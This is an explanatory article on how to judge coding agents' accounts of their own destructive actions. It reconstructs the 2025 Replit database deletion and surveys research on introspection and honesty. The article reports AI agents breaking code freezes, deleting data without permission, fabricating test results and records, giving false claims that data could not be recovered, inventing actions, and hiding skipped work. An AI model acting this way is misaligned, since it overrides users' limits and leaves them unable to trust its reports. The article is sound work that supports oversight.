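# What coding agents said they did and what the records showed: reconstructing destructive incidents

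## What an agent says about its work and what else records it

A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and calls services in a loop to carry out a software task. Users give these agents access to source code, the command line and sometimes live databases, and occasionally an agent destroys something its user wanted to keep. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a production database and Google's Gemini CLI lost a user's files. Each agent gave an explanation of the loss that was wrong or misleading on points that mattered for recovery.

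A user in that position has to decide what to believe before trying to recover anything. The user usually sees the agent's explanation first, because reading a message takes seconds and checking a disk or a hosting company's backups takes longer. If the explanation is wrong, the user may search the wrong folder, restore an old copy over intact data, or give up on data that still exists. A self-account is anything an agent says about its own past actions, their causes or their effects. How much the user should believe a self-account depends on what else recorded the same events, and what gets recorded depends on how the agent runs.

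### One command, from request to result

The model only produces text. A second program, the harness, executes the model's requests, returns the results and stores the session. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, defines the harness as everything in an agent except the model.

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) follows one harmless command through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from the user's request, its standing instructions, a list of available tools and some facts about the machine. The model answers with a tool call, a structured request to run a command, edit a file or query a service. In Bolin's example the tool is the shell (the program that runs typed commands), and the call contains the command `cat README.md`, the directory to run it in and an identifier.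 The harness stores this call before running the command.

The harness then passes the command to the shell, which starts a process, and the operating system does the reading, writing or deleting. A user with missing data cares most about this stage, but an ordinary setup records it worst. Unless somebody has installed separate monitoring, the main trace is the changed disk. Wong and Chen (2026), in *ExecWeave*, a system that collects operating-system events alongside agent logs, warn that a shell command in an agent's log does not prove that the corresponding process ran.

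When the process ends, the harness appends the text the process printed to the conversation, along with the identifier of the original request. The output is now in the context window, the text the model can read when it writes its next message. The model then either requests another tool call or ends the turn by writing a message to the user. The harness stores that message alongside the command output, although the model composed the message and a program printed the output. The loop Bolin describes has no step that compares the message with the output.

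*Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) implements the agent loop in 18 lines of Python for a teaching agent named Ark. One line runs the tool, and the next stores the request with its output. Valente stresses that the model is stateless, retaining nothing between requests, so the harness has to resend whatever the model needs to know about its earlier actions. The harness may resend much less than it stored. Codex, for example, replaces a long conversation with a shorter substitute once it passes a size limit. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the main agent in Claude Code can delegate work to a subagent and gets back only a summary. If the subagent deleted something, the main agent's statement about the deletion is based on that summary.

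An agent may also finish its report before its work takes effect. Ark's model ends by handing over a patch, a list of proposed edits that other code still has to check and apply. Its instructions therefore include the line "Do not claim that the patch was applied." A crash can leave a similar gap in the log. *AgentEvolver* (2026), which describes a self-improving agent system, discusses a process that stops after issuing an operation but before confirming the result. The log then contains the request but no result, and only evidence of the external effect can settle whether the operation went through.

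### Four kinds of self-account

The completion report is the account of its work that an agent gives unprompted when it finishes a task, such as Bolin's example, "I added the architecture.md you asked for". It influences whether the user checks any further. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that it often becomes the primary account of what changed, because developers rarely follow each action and a later agent that resumes the work may rely on it too. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. To decide when to stop checking, some treated test results as guarantees that code was correct, a shortcut that works only if the tests ran. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, print one report that reads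 "All tests pass" beside a log in which every command was a text search over the test files.

A completion report can also leave out a deletion simply because it is short. The reports in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data covered about one action in eleven, so a user can infer very little when a summary lists no destructive command.

An agent's explanation of a failure influences what the user repairs and what they change to prevent another. In a case that Yang and colleagues describe, a user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added some initialization calls and said these would ensure the tables existed. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, which showed that the agent was wrong about the effect of its edit. When challenged, the agent looked again and found that its own routine discarded every block of SQL, the database's command language, because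 each block began with a comment.

Explanations of why the model itself did something are harder to test. A stored session can show what text was in the context window before a command, but not which part of that text led to the command. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to trace agents' actions, separates what happened from what influenced an outcome and from what evidence supports a conclusion. In its example, a false note in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting any conclusion. When an agent says that it misread an instruction, the user can check that the instruction was there, but there is no separate record of the misreading.

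A confession is the account an agent gives of its own actions after a user challenges it about damage. It affects how much damage the user thinks there is and whether the same agent gets to attempt the repair. People tend to believe admissions because admitting fault usually harms the person who does it, but that reason applies poorly to a language model. A confession can also contain new errors. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) includes a bug report from a developer who had told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add code without modifying any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. When the developer objected, the agent replied that it had reverted the file and that `git diff`, which lists uncommitted changes, showed none, but the changes were still there.

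Even when an agent's retraction looks sincere, it may not settle what happened. Yang and colleagues collected 395 claims that agents had conceded or corrected after a user's challenge. For 56 of them, the surviving records were not enough to establish what state the work had been in.

A recoverability claim is an agent's statement that lost data can or cannot be restored. It influences whether, and how urgently, the user tries to restore the data. A false "cannot" is probably the more harmful error, because the user may give up on data that a backup still holds and let the backup expire. A false "can" also does harm if the user keeps working and overwrites what was left. Unlike the other self-accounts, recoverability claims often concern systems that the agent never touched during the session. If the agent made no tool call to check the hosting company's backups, its statement about them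 rests on general knowledge or a guess.

### Four things a record may show

To test any of these accounts, a user needs to know what was requested, what the system returned, what changed, and what was there before. *Contract2Tool* (2026), a paper on learning what software tools require and alter, defines a full trace of a tool call in nearly the same way: the state before, the tool, its arguments, the status, the output and the state after. A harness routinely logs the tool, arguments, status and output, but its log includes the states before and after only if the agent happened to check them.

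In an invented example, Ana keeps a year of invoices in a folder named `exports` inside her project, and she asks an agent to clear out old build files. Later she cannot find the invoices. The stored session contains one relevant tool call, `rm -rf exports`, which returned no text and an exit status of zero, the conventional code for success. Ana checks the project and finds no `exports` in it. The agent tells her that it permanently deleted her invoices.

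A log entry showing that `rm -rf` succeeded is consistent with at least three events: the command deleted the folder, found nothing to delete, or removed only a link to the folder. The command `rm` removes files, `-r` makes it descend into folders, and `-f` stops it from asking for confirmation. Under the standard from The Open Group (2024), `-f` also suppresses the error message for a target that does not exist and leaves the exit status unchanged, so a command that deleted nothing can return the same status as one that deleted everything. If the target is a symbolic link, a pointer to a folder stored elsewhere, the standard has `rm` remove the link without touching the folder.

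| What stood at `exports` before | What the command removed | What Ana has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A folder containing the invoices | The folder and every file in it | Restore the files from a copy, or try to recover them from the disk |
| Nothing, because a colleague had moved the folder the day before | Nothing | Ask the colleague |
| A symbolic link to a folder on another disk | The link | Recreate the link |

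The request and the returned result are the same in every row, and the project looks the same afterwards, so only evidence of its earlier state can distinguish the rows. A detailed directory listing from earlier in the session would be enough, if the agent had made one. Running `rm` with `-v`, which prints the name of each file it removes, would also have helped.

Evidence about the earlier state is also limited. A listing gives Ana the names of the invoices but not their contents. A backup from Monday gives her the contents and proves that the invoices existed then, but it doesn't show whether they were still in `exports` when the agent ran its command on Thursday.

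Nothing in the session shows whether the files were deleted "permanently", as the agent said. The claim is doubtful for `rm` in general, because the manual for GNU's *rm*, a widely used version of the command, warns that a removed file's contents can usually be recovered. If Ana believes the agent, she may keep working on the same disk, and new files can overwrite the deleted data.

### Where the evidence comes from

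The session transcript is the sequence of messages, tool calls and returned results that the harness stores. It is the natural source for what the model requested and what results it received, but not every harness keeps one. Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to a file on the user's machine, whereas Ark holds its history in working memory and loses it when the run ends.

State evidence is what a user can observe directly in the files, database or service after the event, without relying on the transcript. Examples are what Ana saw when she looked inside the project folder and the output of a `git diff` that a developer runs personally.

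A checkpoint is a saved state of a project, and sometimes of its database and conversation. Returning to a checkpoint is called a rollback. Checkpoints provide the earlier state that Ana lacked, but what they cover depends on the product. Claude Code's checkpoints, for example, cover files but not remote databases.

A provider record is a log, backup or copy of a deleted item held by the company that hosts the agent, database or service. It may survive when everything on the user's machine is gone, and the agent often can't see it.

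Of these, the transcript is the easiest for users to confuse with the agent's own account, since they see both in the same window. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich distinguish the two by who writes them. The agent writes a session's stated plan and final report, while the harness logs the executed tool calls as they happen. A reader can therefore check the plan and report against the log, which the agent did not write.

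The harness's log is more independent of the model than the agent's own account, but it is neither fully independent nor complete. The model chooses the commands, which gives it some influence over their output. If it runs `echo "backup complete"`, the log will record those words as program output even if no backup was made. The harness also records only what passes through it. One tool call can start a script that deletes a thousand files and prints a single line, and *AgentSight* (2025), which presents a monitoring system, says that application-level logging cannot see system actions outside its own process. Add-on recorders can miss more. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) captures Codex sessions partly through hooks, small programs that the harness triggers at points such as before and after a tool call. It also keeps a full copy of the transcript because hooks may not intercept every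 kind of tool use.

An agent could also, in principle, tamper with its own transcript. Claude Code's transcript is a plain text file on a machine where the agent can run any command the user could, if its permissions allow. A cryptographic signature would make later alterations detectable, but *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that a valid signature does not show that a record includes every relevant fact or that its claims are true.

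Comparing an agent's account with the records doesn't always establish whether the account is true. An unfaithful claim is a statement in an agent's report that the agent's own records contradict or do not support. Yang and colleagues separate these two cases because an unsupported statement may still be true. When an agent told the developer it had reverted the configuration file, the file itself contradicted the claim. In Ana's case, the records only fail to support the claim. Her agent may well have deleted the invoices, but even a complete transcript can't settle this for her unless she finds out what was in `exports` before the command ran.

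## Why an agent can misstate what it did

An agent explaining an earlier action could draw on the text in its context window, and it might also have some access to the internal processing that led to the action. Researchers disagree about whether models have any such access. Without it, the agent could explain its motives no better than a person with the log, who can read the same text.

### The dispute over asking "why"

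Programmers argued about this in a July 2025 Hacker News thread, mirrored on frontpage, about the Gemini CLI loss. One of them, dkersten, had given Claude a to-do list. Claude started on an item that was already checked off, deleted all the files in the database source directory and began writing new ones. When dkersten stopped it and asked why, it replied, roughly, that it thought it was supposed to do the task, saw that the directory already had files, and so deleted them.

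Another commenter, chowells, questioned why anyone would ask such a tool that question. In chowells's view, the tool can't think about its own thinking, so it will role-play how a human might answer, and the answer will never have any predictive power.

A third commenter, gpm, agreed about metacognition but still found the question useful. The harness usually resends the earlier context with the follow-up question, so the agent can reread what happened much faster than a person could, and some interfaces never show the user the raw context. gpm used the answers to find faults in the tool, checking whether the model received word that a terminal command had failed, whether it got the full output, and whether the editor had left out a file that the user told it to send, which was a bug gpm had run into.

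A model may be able to explain its own error by rereading the context that led to it, gpm argued in reply to ilikepi, who found the idea absurd. Guessing why a past step went wrong is a different task from working out the right step, and a model that fails once may succeed on the next try. In a session that gpm quoted, Claude set out to remove an unused function but deleted the whole source file. It correctly wrote that it had made a mistake, then ran an undo command. According to gpm, this was the wrong command and worked only by luck, because a standing instruction had made the agent save its work after every terminal command.

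One objection, from nullc, was that the user can read the context too, and with more insight. As a test, nullc suggested giving the model an invented history and asking why it did those things, expecting it to give reasons for actions it never took.

The two sides are mostly talking about different parts of an answer. Claude told dkersten that it saw files in the directory before deleting them. The log can confirm that, and gpm is right that the agent may find the relevant line first. Claude also said it thought it was supposed to do the task. No line in the log could confirm that, and if chowells is right, that part of the answer is worthless.

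### Experiments on self-knowledge

The claim about predictive power is testable, and Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested something close to it. They had 18 models make yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a described patient has heart disease, and explain each one. Other models then predicted how the first model would judge a slightly different case, once with its explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

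(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

An explanation that raised accuracy from 70 to 79 percent would score 0.3. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the models scored between 0.11 and 0.37. The models' own explanations also raised accuracy more than explanations from other models, even stronger ones, that had given the same answer.

"Never" is therefore too strong, but between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one traffic dilemma, GPT-5.2 explained that it would drive straight on because it avoided taking active measures, then chose to swerve when the experimenters swapped the pedestrians' genders. The study also concerns judgments that a model makes repeatedly, where an explanation can state a rule, whereas somebody asking about a deletion wants the cause of one event.

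The models in that study may have explained themselves better because they could observe something that outsiders can't. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, calls this the privileged access hypothesis. On this hypothesis, a suitably prompted model can access internal variables that nobody can reliably recover from its behaviour. The review cites a negative result, in which models predicted their own sampling temperature (which controls how random their output is) no better than they predicted other models'. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. It describes a positive result, in which a model fine-tuned to predict its own behaviour did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour.

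Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models notice direct changes to their internal state. Lindsey recorded a model's activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) for a given word, added them to its activations while it was answering something else, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. When nothing was injected, the production models reported no injections in 100 trials.

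A second experiment by Lindsey resembles nullc's test. Lindsey inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's response and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called it an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into the model's internal state before the word appeared, the model more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for having thought of it. Injecting the concept after the word had no such effect, so the model's answer depended partly on its earlier internal state. On this evidence nullc was too pessimistic, since the model usually disowned the inserted word when its internal state had not been altered to match.

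Lindsey stresses that models still usually fail, and others doubt that the successes show introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a model could pass the first test just by detecting that something is odd. They added trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept, but left its activations unchanged. Two openly available models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, had passed the first test, but they often labelled these trials as injections too. When given "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, neither model could reliably distinguish prompt manipulation from injection. Claude might do better, but researchers outside Anthropic cannot test this because they cannot alter its activations.

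A model also seems able to notice that something is wrong without knowing what it is. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), open models often detected that a concept had been injected but named the wrong one, often guessing "apple". Training may narrow this gap. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a study in which light fine-tuning brought detection to 95.5 percent and correct naming to 71.2 percent. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) found that models trained to explain themselves could keep track of later changes in their own behaviour. The agents people run today may not have had such training.

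The experiment in *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) is the one most like a user's question about an incident, because the experimenter knew the cause. Eftekharizadeh added a sentence to each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. This raised the rate at which three small models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked why they had chosen it, three of the four models tested credited the expert in at most 1.8 percent of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4 percent. The sentence was still in the context window, so the models could reread it. Eftekharizadeh cautions that a model may use a cause internally without mentioning it, but the omission is just as misleading to a user who relies on the explanation. The three models whose answers shifted have between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters,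 probably far fewer than frontier coding agents, so the rates may not carry over to those agents.

None of these experiments asked an agent about a destructive command from earlier in a long session. Even if privileged access is real, the model is stateless, so any internal trace of an earlier decision has to come from processing the earlier text again. Once the harness has summarised or dropped that text, the agent can draw on neither the text nor the trace.

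### Gaps and misreadings in the context window

Many wrong accounts arise because the model had bad information, and explaining them doesn't require a theory of introspection. Sometimes a tool result never reaches the model, for example because the harness crashes or a bug drops a file or an exit status. The transcript then usually shows a tool call with a missing or empty result, followed by a message that describes an outcome anyway. The problem is harder to spot if the harness stored the result but failed to send it, because the transcript will contain text the model never received and the agent will appear to have ignored it. Only a copy of the request sent to the model would show what it received.

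Truncation and summarising cause subtler errors, because the model has part of the result and can fill in the rest. In gpm's experience, agents sometimes got command output cut too short to be useful. In the log, this appears as a truncation notice, an output that stops partway, or a summary in place of the original messages. If the harness kept the full output elsewhere, the user can check whether the missing part contradicts the agent's account. The summary may also come from a subagent. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges its Opus 5 model can relay subagents' claims to users without verifying them.

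The model may also receive an error and carry on as if the command had worked. This leaves the clearest trace of all, because the log shows an error message or failing exit status, followed by a command or message from the agent that assumes success. The Gemini CLI agent gave a version of this explanation for the files it lost. A misleading success signal, which `rm -f` can give, is a different case because the log contains no error for the model to miss.

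### Invented causes and agreement with the user

When a user asks for a reason and the context doesn't contain one, the model can still write a plausible one. The clearest examples come from an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) at the research lab Transluce examined in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. They gave it no tool for running code, so any claim that it had run code was false. People and automated investigator agents talked with it, and the researchers searched the transcripts for claims that it had taken actions.

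In one conversation, a user asked for a large prime number. The model gave a number and said it had run a program to test it. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, the model said it had made a copying error and that the original was lost. It had not run a program or copied anything, and there was no original. In another conversation, it said it had run code on a laptop outside the chat. Chowdhury and colleagues found such claims more often in OpenAI's reasoning models than in its GPT models.

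Chowdhury and colleagues proposed missing context as part of the explanation. These models write out private reasoning before they answer, and the system discarded that reasoning between turns. When a user asked how the model had arrived at an answer, the model could no longer read its earlier reasoning. It could have replied that it didn't know, but training may have made that reply unlikely. The researchers did not test this hypothesis by restoring the reasoning.

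An invented action is easy to catch, because the transcript has no tool call matching the claim. An invented cause is harder to catch, but the user can check whether the thing the agent blames (a misleading message, a timeout, a confusing file name) appears in the transcript before the action. If it doesn't, the explanation has no support. If it does, the explanation is possible, though Eftekharizadeh's models show that the real cause can easily be a different line of the same text. A coherent account may also describe the plan the agent announced at the start rather than what it went on to do.

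Accusations such as "you deleted my database" also distort accounts, because models tend to echo views that users express, a habit researchers call sycophancy. The sign of this is an agent reversing its account after the user objects, without having run a command in between that could have given it new evidence. Such reversals are as consistent with a model that would have agreed with a false accusation as with one that had known the truth all along, which is how another commenter in the Hacker News thread, somehnguy, interpreted them.

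Models can admit to things that never happened. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* describes a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI trained to confess when it had broken the rules. Across five tests for hallucination, it made something up and admitted it in 39.2 percent of cases, and in another 11 percent it admitted to making something up when it had not. More than a fifth of its admissions were false. It failed to confess to a real hallucination in only 2.9 percent of cases. OpenAI had trained this model to be forthcoming, and nobody was accusing it of anything, so the rates are weak evidence of how an ordinary agent would respond to an angry user. But they show that a model that readily admits fault can make false admissions along with true ones.

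### Training that rewards apparent success

The errors described so far could make an agent's work look better or worse than it was, but training may make the favourable errors more common. Developers improve agents by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader can't distinguish finished work from work that only looks finished, it rewards both.

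Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, 2026) draws mostly on work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large, hard-to-check tasks, the models stopped early, said they had finished, and left out or played down what they had skipped. When given a small project that involved reproducing a published paper, Opus 4.5 often skipped substantial parts without saying so. Greenblatt calls this "apparent-success-seeking" and suspects that poor incentives in reinforcement learning cause it. The evidence is one researcher's experience with unusually difficult work, and Greenblatt expects the problem to be much rarer in ordinary, closely supervised programming.

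In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment on the suspected cause. They took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a reinforcement learning run and made two copies of each. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards completing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other on documents with the two preferences reversed. They then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool it needed to finish the job.

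| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Each figure comes from about 300 runs. A second task, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. The late snapshot's 87 percent was close to its rate before fine-tuning on the documents, so the notable change is the drop to 9 percent after the model learned that the grader rewarded honesty. These snapshots had no safety training and were not the o3 that OpenAI released, which limits what we can infer about agents in use. The results do support Greenblatt's suspicion that reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend on what the grader rewards.

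A single transcript can hardly prove that training caused a misstatement. It can show that a step failed or was skipped and that the agent's report omitted this. Omissions that consistently favour the agent across many sessions would be stronger evidence. Greenblatt also found that when the model was asked directly whether it had completed all the instructions, it typically said immediately that it had not. This suggests that the model had the information but left it out of its report. If a result had never reached the model, asking would not reveal it. However, an agent that merely agrees with its questioner might also say it had not finished, so the user still has to check the work.

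### "Panicked", "hallucinated", "confabulated" and "lied"

People describe these failures in words that imply something about the model's state of mind. Anyone who says that an agent panicked, as Replit's agent said of itself, is claiming that something like fear caused the action. To support that claim, researchers would have to measure such a state inside the model and show that changing it changes the behaviour. A transcript shows at most a run of hasty commands. The agent's own use of the word adds little evidence. Some of the models Lindsey tested described emotional reactions to injected concepts, and Lindsey could verify that they had detected the concepts but not that they had the emotions.

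"Hallucinated" means that the model produced content with no basis in what it was given. The word implies nothing about intent, but to justify it, somebody has to search the context for a basis and find none. It fits o3's imaginary laptop, but fits poorly when the agent read an error message in the log as success, because the agent had the evidence and misread it.

"Confabulated" comes from psychology, where it describes invented explanations that people sincerely give for their own behaviour. Calling an agent's explanation confabulated implies that the stated cause is false and that the model wasn't trying to deceive. Lindsey had planted the real cause, so could safely use the word. After an incident, nobody knows the real cause that precisely, and claiming that the model was sincere takes as much evidence as claiming that it lied. Greenblatt suspects confabulation and motivated reasoning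 more than deliberate deceit, but finds it hard to tell whether a model believes its own excuses for stopping early.

Commenters in the Hacker News thread also argued over the word "lied". One commenter, johnisgood, said that lying requires an intent to deceive, which language models can't form because they have no goals, mental states or consciousness. He compared their apparent intent to a thermostat "trying" to hold a temperature. Another, recursive, answered that models can have objectives, that deception can advance those objectives, and that people need some word for this. They disagree about whether lying requires a conscious mind or only a functional objective.

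On the functional reading, there could at least be evidence that a model lied. It would have to show that the truth was available to the model and that the false statement depended on what it would achieve. Højmark and colleagues' comparison tests the second condition by changing what the model believes the grader rewards. They also print reasoning in which the late snapshot calls its own plan "explicit deception" before making the promise it is about to break. They chose that passage for its clarity, and they warn that a model's written reasoning often doesn't correspond neatly to what it does. A user whose database was deleted has one run, no altered copies to compare it with, and perhaps no access to the reasoning, which is rarely enough to conclude that the agent lied. Smyth and colleagues avoid the problem by counting a report as an overclaim whenever evidence in the agent's own context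 contradicts it, whatever the agent intended.

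## The Replit database deletion of July 2025

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, which organises an online community and events for people who build software businesses. In July 2025 he spent nine days making an app for that community on Replit, a service where customers describe the software they want and an agent writes and runs it, a practice known as vibe coding. Lemkin posted about the project on X almost every day, and on 18 July he reported that the agent had deleted his production database, which held the app's live data.

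Replit hosted the agent, the app and the database, so it was best placed to know what happened. Everyone else has had to rely on Lemkin's posts, his screenshots of the agent's messages, and a few statements from Replit and its chief executive, Amjad Masad. Reporters mostly worked from the same screenshots, so a detail reported by five outlets may come from a single message by the agent.

### The order of events

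Press accounts often conflated separate problems. SFist, a San Francisco news site, reported that the agent fabricated reports and user data to cover up the deletion. According to Lemkin's posts, the fabrications came before the deletion. Rebholz (2025), in *Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue*, went through the posts day by day and noted that Lemkin complained of fake people in the database on 13 July, five days before he found it empty. For the days after the deletion, the best sources are The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) and LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), which reproduces several of the posts with their dates.

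| Date in July 2025 | What happened, according to Lemkin's posts and Replit's statements |
|---|---|
| 10 | Lemkin starts building the app. |
| 13 | The app stops working. The agent adds invented people to the database and overwrites data without asking. |
| 16 | The agent admits that it made up test results, using values written into the code instead of the data the test needed. |
| 17 | Lemkin complains of fake data, fake reports and lies about a unit test, a small automatic check of one part of the program. |
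| Night of 17 to 18 | Lemkin returns to the project during a code freeze and finds the database empty. The agent confesses to deleting it and tells him that a rollback cannot restore it. |
| 18 or 19 | Lemkin reports that the rollback worked. |
| 20 | The agent breaks another code freeze. Masad responds publicly and announces fixes. |

Some of these dates vary by a day between outlets. The Register dates Lemkin's post about the successful rollback to 19 July, while LatestLY's copy is dated 18 July, perhaps because of time zones. The Register also places the complaint about the unit test a day later than TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* does, but both place it before the deletion.

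The 4,000 invented records are harder to date. Lemkin mentioned a 4,000-record database of fictional people in a LinkedIn video that The Register described, apparently without saying when the agent had created it. Fake people were already appearing on 13 July, so there is no good reason to assume that the agent invented these 4,000 to replace the deleted records. In the same video, Lemkin said he had told the agent "eleven times in ALL CAPS not to do this". The Register quotes this just after mentioning the fictional people, but SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* links the eleven warnings to the code freeze. Nobody has published the warnings themselves, which would show what Lemkin had prohibited.

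The evidence for the false test results is Lemkin's own experience of the app and the agent's admission. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the agent also wrongly described nearly every system as working in a performance report. These complaints are more credible than much of the later story because Lemkin could see for himself that the app was broken.

A code freeze is a period during which nobody may change the software. Lemkin's consisted only of instructions, although Fortune described it as a protective measure for production systems and the agent called it a "protection freeze". He had typed some of the instructions to the agent, and a line in `replit.md`, a project file of directions for the agent, read "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". SaaStr later wrote that Replit's architecture made it impossible to enforce a freeze. By Lemkin's account, the agent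 had ignored earlier freezes, and on 20 July it broke another seconds after he posted that tools like Replit could not enforce one. Because the agent often broke freezes without deleting anything, we can infer little about what emptied the database from the fact that it broke a freeze.

### The command in the confession

The agent's messages don't fit well with most retellings of the incident, in which the agent saw empty query results, panicked, and destroyed the database by running `npm run db:push`. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* transcribes several of these messages.

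In the first message, the agent told Lemkin that the system had worked when he last logged in but that "the database appears empty", and that something must have cleared it since. In a later message, it admitted running `npm run db:push` without permission. It said it had panicked on seeing the empty database and had thought the command was safe because Drizzle had reported "No changes detected".

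Drizzle is a tool that connects an app's code to its database. Its push command compares the tables described in the code with the tables in the database, then changes the database to match the code. If someone has removed a table from the code, a push can delete that table and all its data from the database. `npm run db:push` runs whatever command the project has stored under the name `db:push`, which is normally Drizzle's push command in a project that uses Drizzle.

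The agent said the database already looked empty before it ran the push. If it was empty, the push had no data to delete. Drizzle prints "No changes detected" and alters nothing when the schema in the code already matches the database's. So the command may have been both unauthorised and harmless.

The conflicting accounts of whether Lemkin was present also support this reading. The agent said that Lemkin had immediately objected with "No" and "Stop", which would mean he was there when it ran the command. Yet in his first angry post, Lemkin asked whether Replit had deleted his database "between my last session and now". Perhaps something emptied the database while he was away, and the agent then ran the push in front of him and later blamed the loss on the command he had objected to. The early queries may instead have failed for some other reason while the data was still there, or the agent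 may have gotten the order of events wrong. Only a timestamped log could show which explanation is right.

Commenters on Hacker News proposed other causes. One of them, bluelightning2k, doubted that a model would simply decide to delete a database, and suspected either a schema migration (a change to the table structure) that required a reset or a delete statement that matched far more rows than intended. Dylan16807 replied that the post named `db:push`, and bluelightning2k answered that this information was "filtered through the AI". Another commenter, maxbond, read Lemkin's thread as saying that failing unit tests had led the agent to rerun a migration script, which wiped the tables. The Register reported that Lemkin later found Replit unable to guarantee that it could run a unit test without deleting a database. Tests often reset the database they run against, so a test run is also a plausible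 cause, although nobody has shown that one took place that night.

The agent made its most quoted admission in reply to a leading question. According to heise online, this came after the message about the push. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that Lemkin asked whether "you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze". The agent said yes and, in LatestLY's transcription, repeated the accusation almost word for word. Models tend to agree with users, so this reply adds very little to the evidence unless the agent had first checked a log or run a query. The published screenshots don't show whether it did.

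Lemkin also accused the agent of hiding the deletion. The published message closest to concealment is the first, in which the agent attributed the empty database to an unspecified event. That message was badly misleading if the push caused the loss. But if something else had emptied the database before Lemkin returned, the message was accurate and the agent's confession was misleading.

The strongest evidence that the agent deleted anything comes from Replit's chief executive, Masad, who wrote on 20 July that "Replit agent in development deleted data from the production database". He had little reason to confirm an embarrassing fiction about his own product, so his statement answers the Hacker News commenter who called the whole affair a hoax. But Masad did not name a command or a time. Gil's *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session* reports that Masad also promised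 a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened", so Replit had not finished working that out.

For the panic there is only the agent's word. A log could at least have confirmed the empty results that it said came first.

### What was lost, and how much

The incident destroyed data. Masad said so, SaaStr's account lists only records as lost, and Lemkin was working on the same service again by 19 July. Gil's headline instead refers to a "codebase", meaning the app's program files, and ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident* uses the same word before describing a database. The distinction matters for recovery because an ordinary version history of the code would have contained none of the missing contacts.

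The agent also said it had destroyed "months of work", and several outlets repeated the claim. For the app, at least, the agent overstated the damage. Lemkin had started the app on 10 July, and SaaStr described nine days and more than 100 hours of work. The contact data might have taken months to collect before that, but no published evidence shows it.

The most repeated figures, about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies, come from the agent. LatestLY and Tom's Hardware attribute them to its confession, which gave 1,206 executives and "1,196+" companies. Fortune and others then rounded the figures and reported them as fact. SaaStr printed them with the same odd plus sign, which suggests it copied the agent's message instead of counting the records.

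The database was empty, so the agent could not have got these figures by counting records. They are precise enough that it probably found them in earlier output or in a file. They are probably about right, because SaaStr published them after it had the data back and could have corrected a large error. It's unclear how many of the records described real people. Lemkin said the app was a demo containing real data, according to heise online, but the agent had been adding fictional people to the database for days, and nobody has published a breakdown.

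Records that could have settled these questions existed in July 2025. Replit presumably had logs of the agent's commands, and its database supplier kept a history that could reconstruct the database at a chosen moment. An engineer could have stepped through the night of 17 July to find when the data disappeared, then compared that time with the command log. Replit has not published the logs, such a comparison or the promised postmortem. Its blog post about the incident was 589 words long and, judging by the summary in Plushcap's *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding*, mostly listed new features. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Lemkin never posted his exact prompts or the full sequence of events either. Without these records, accounts of the command, the motive and the counts all depend on the agent's confession.

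### The claim that nothing could bring the data back

The agent's worst error, from Lemkin's point of view, was making four false statements about recovery. He wrote that it had assured him Replit's rollback did not support databases, that a rollback was impossible in this case, and that it had destroyed all versions of the database. According to heise online, it also told him there were no automatic backups.

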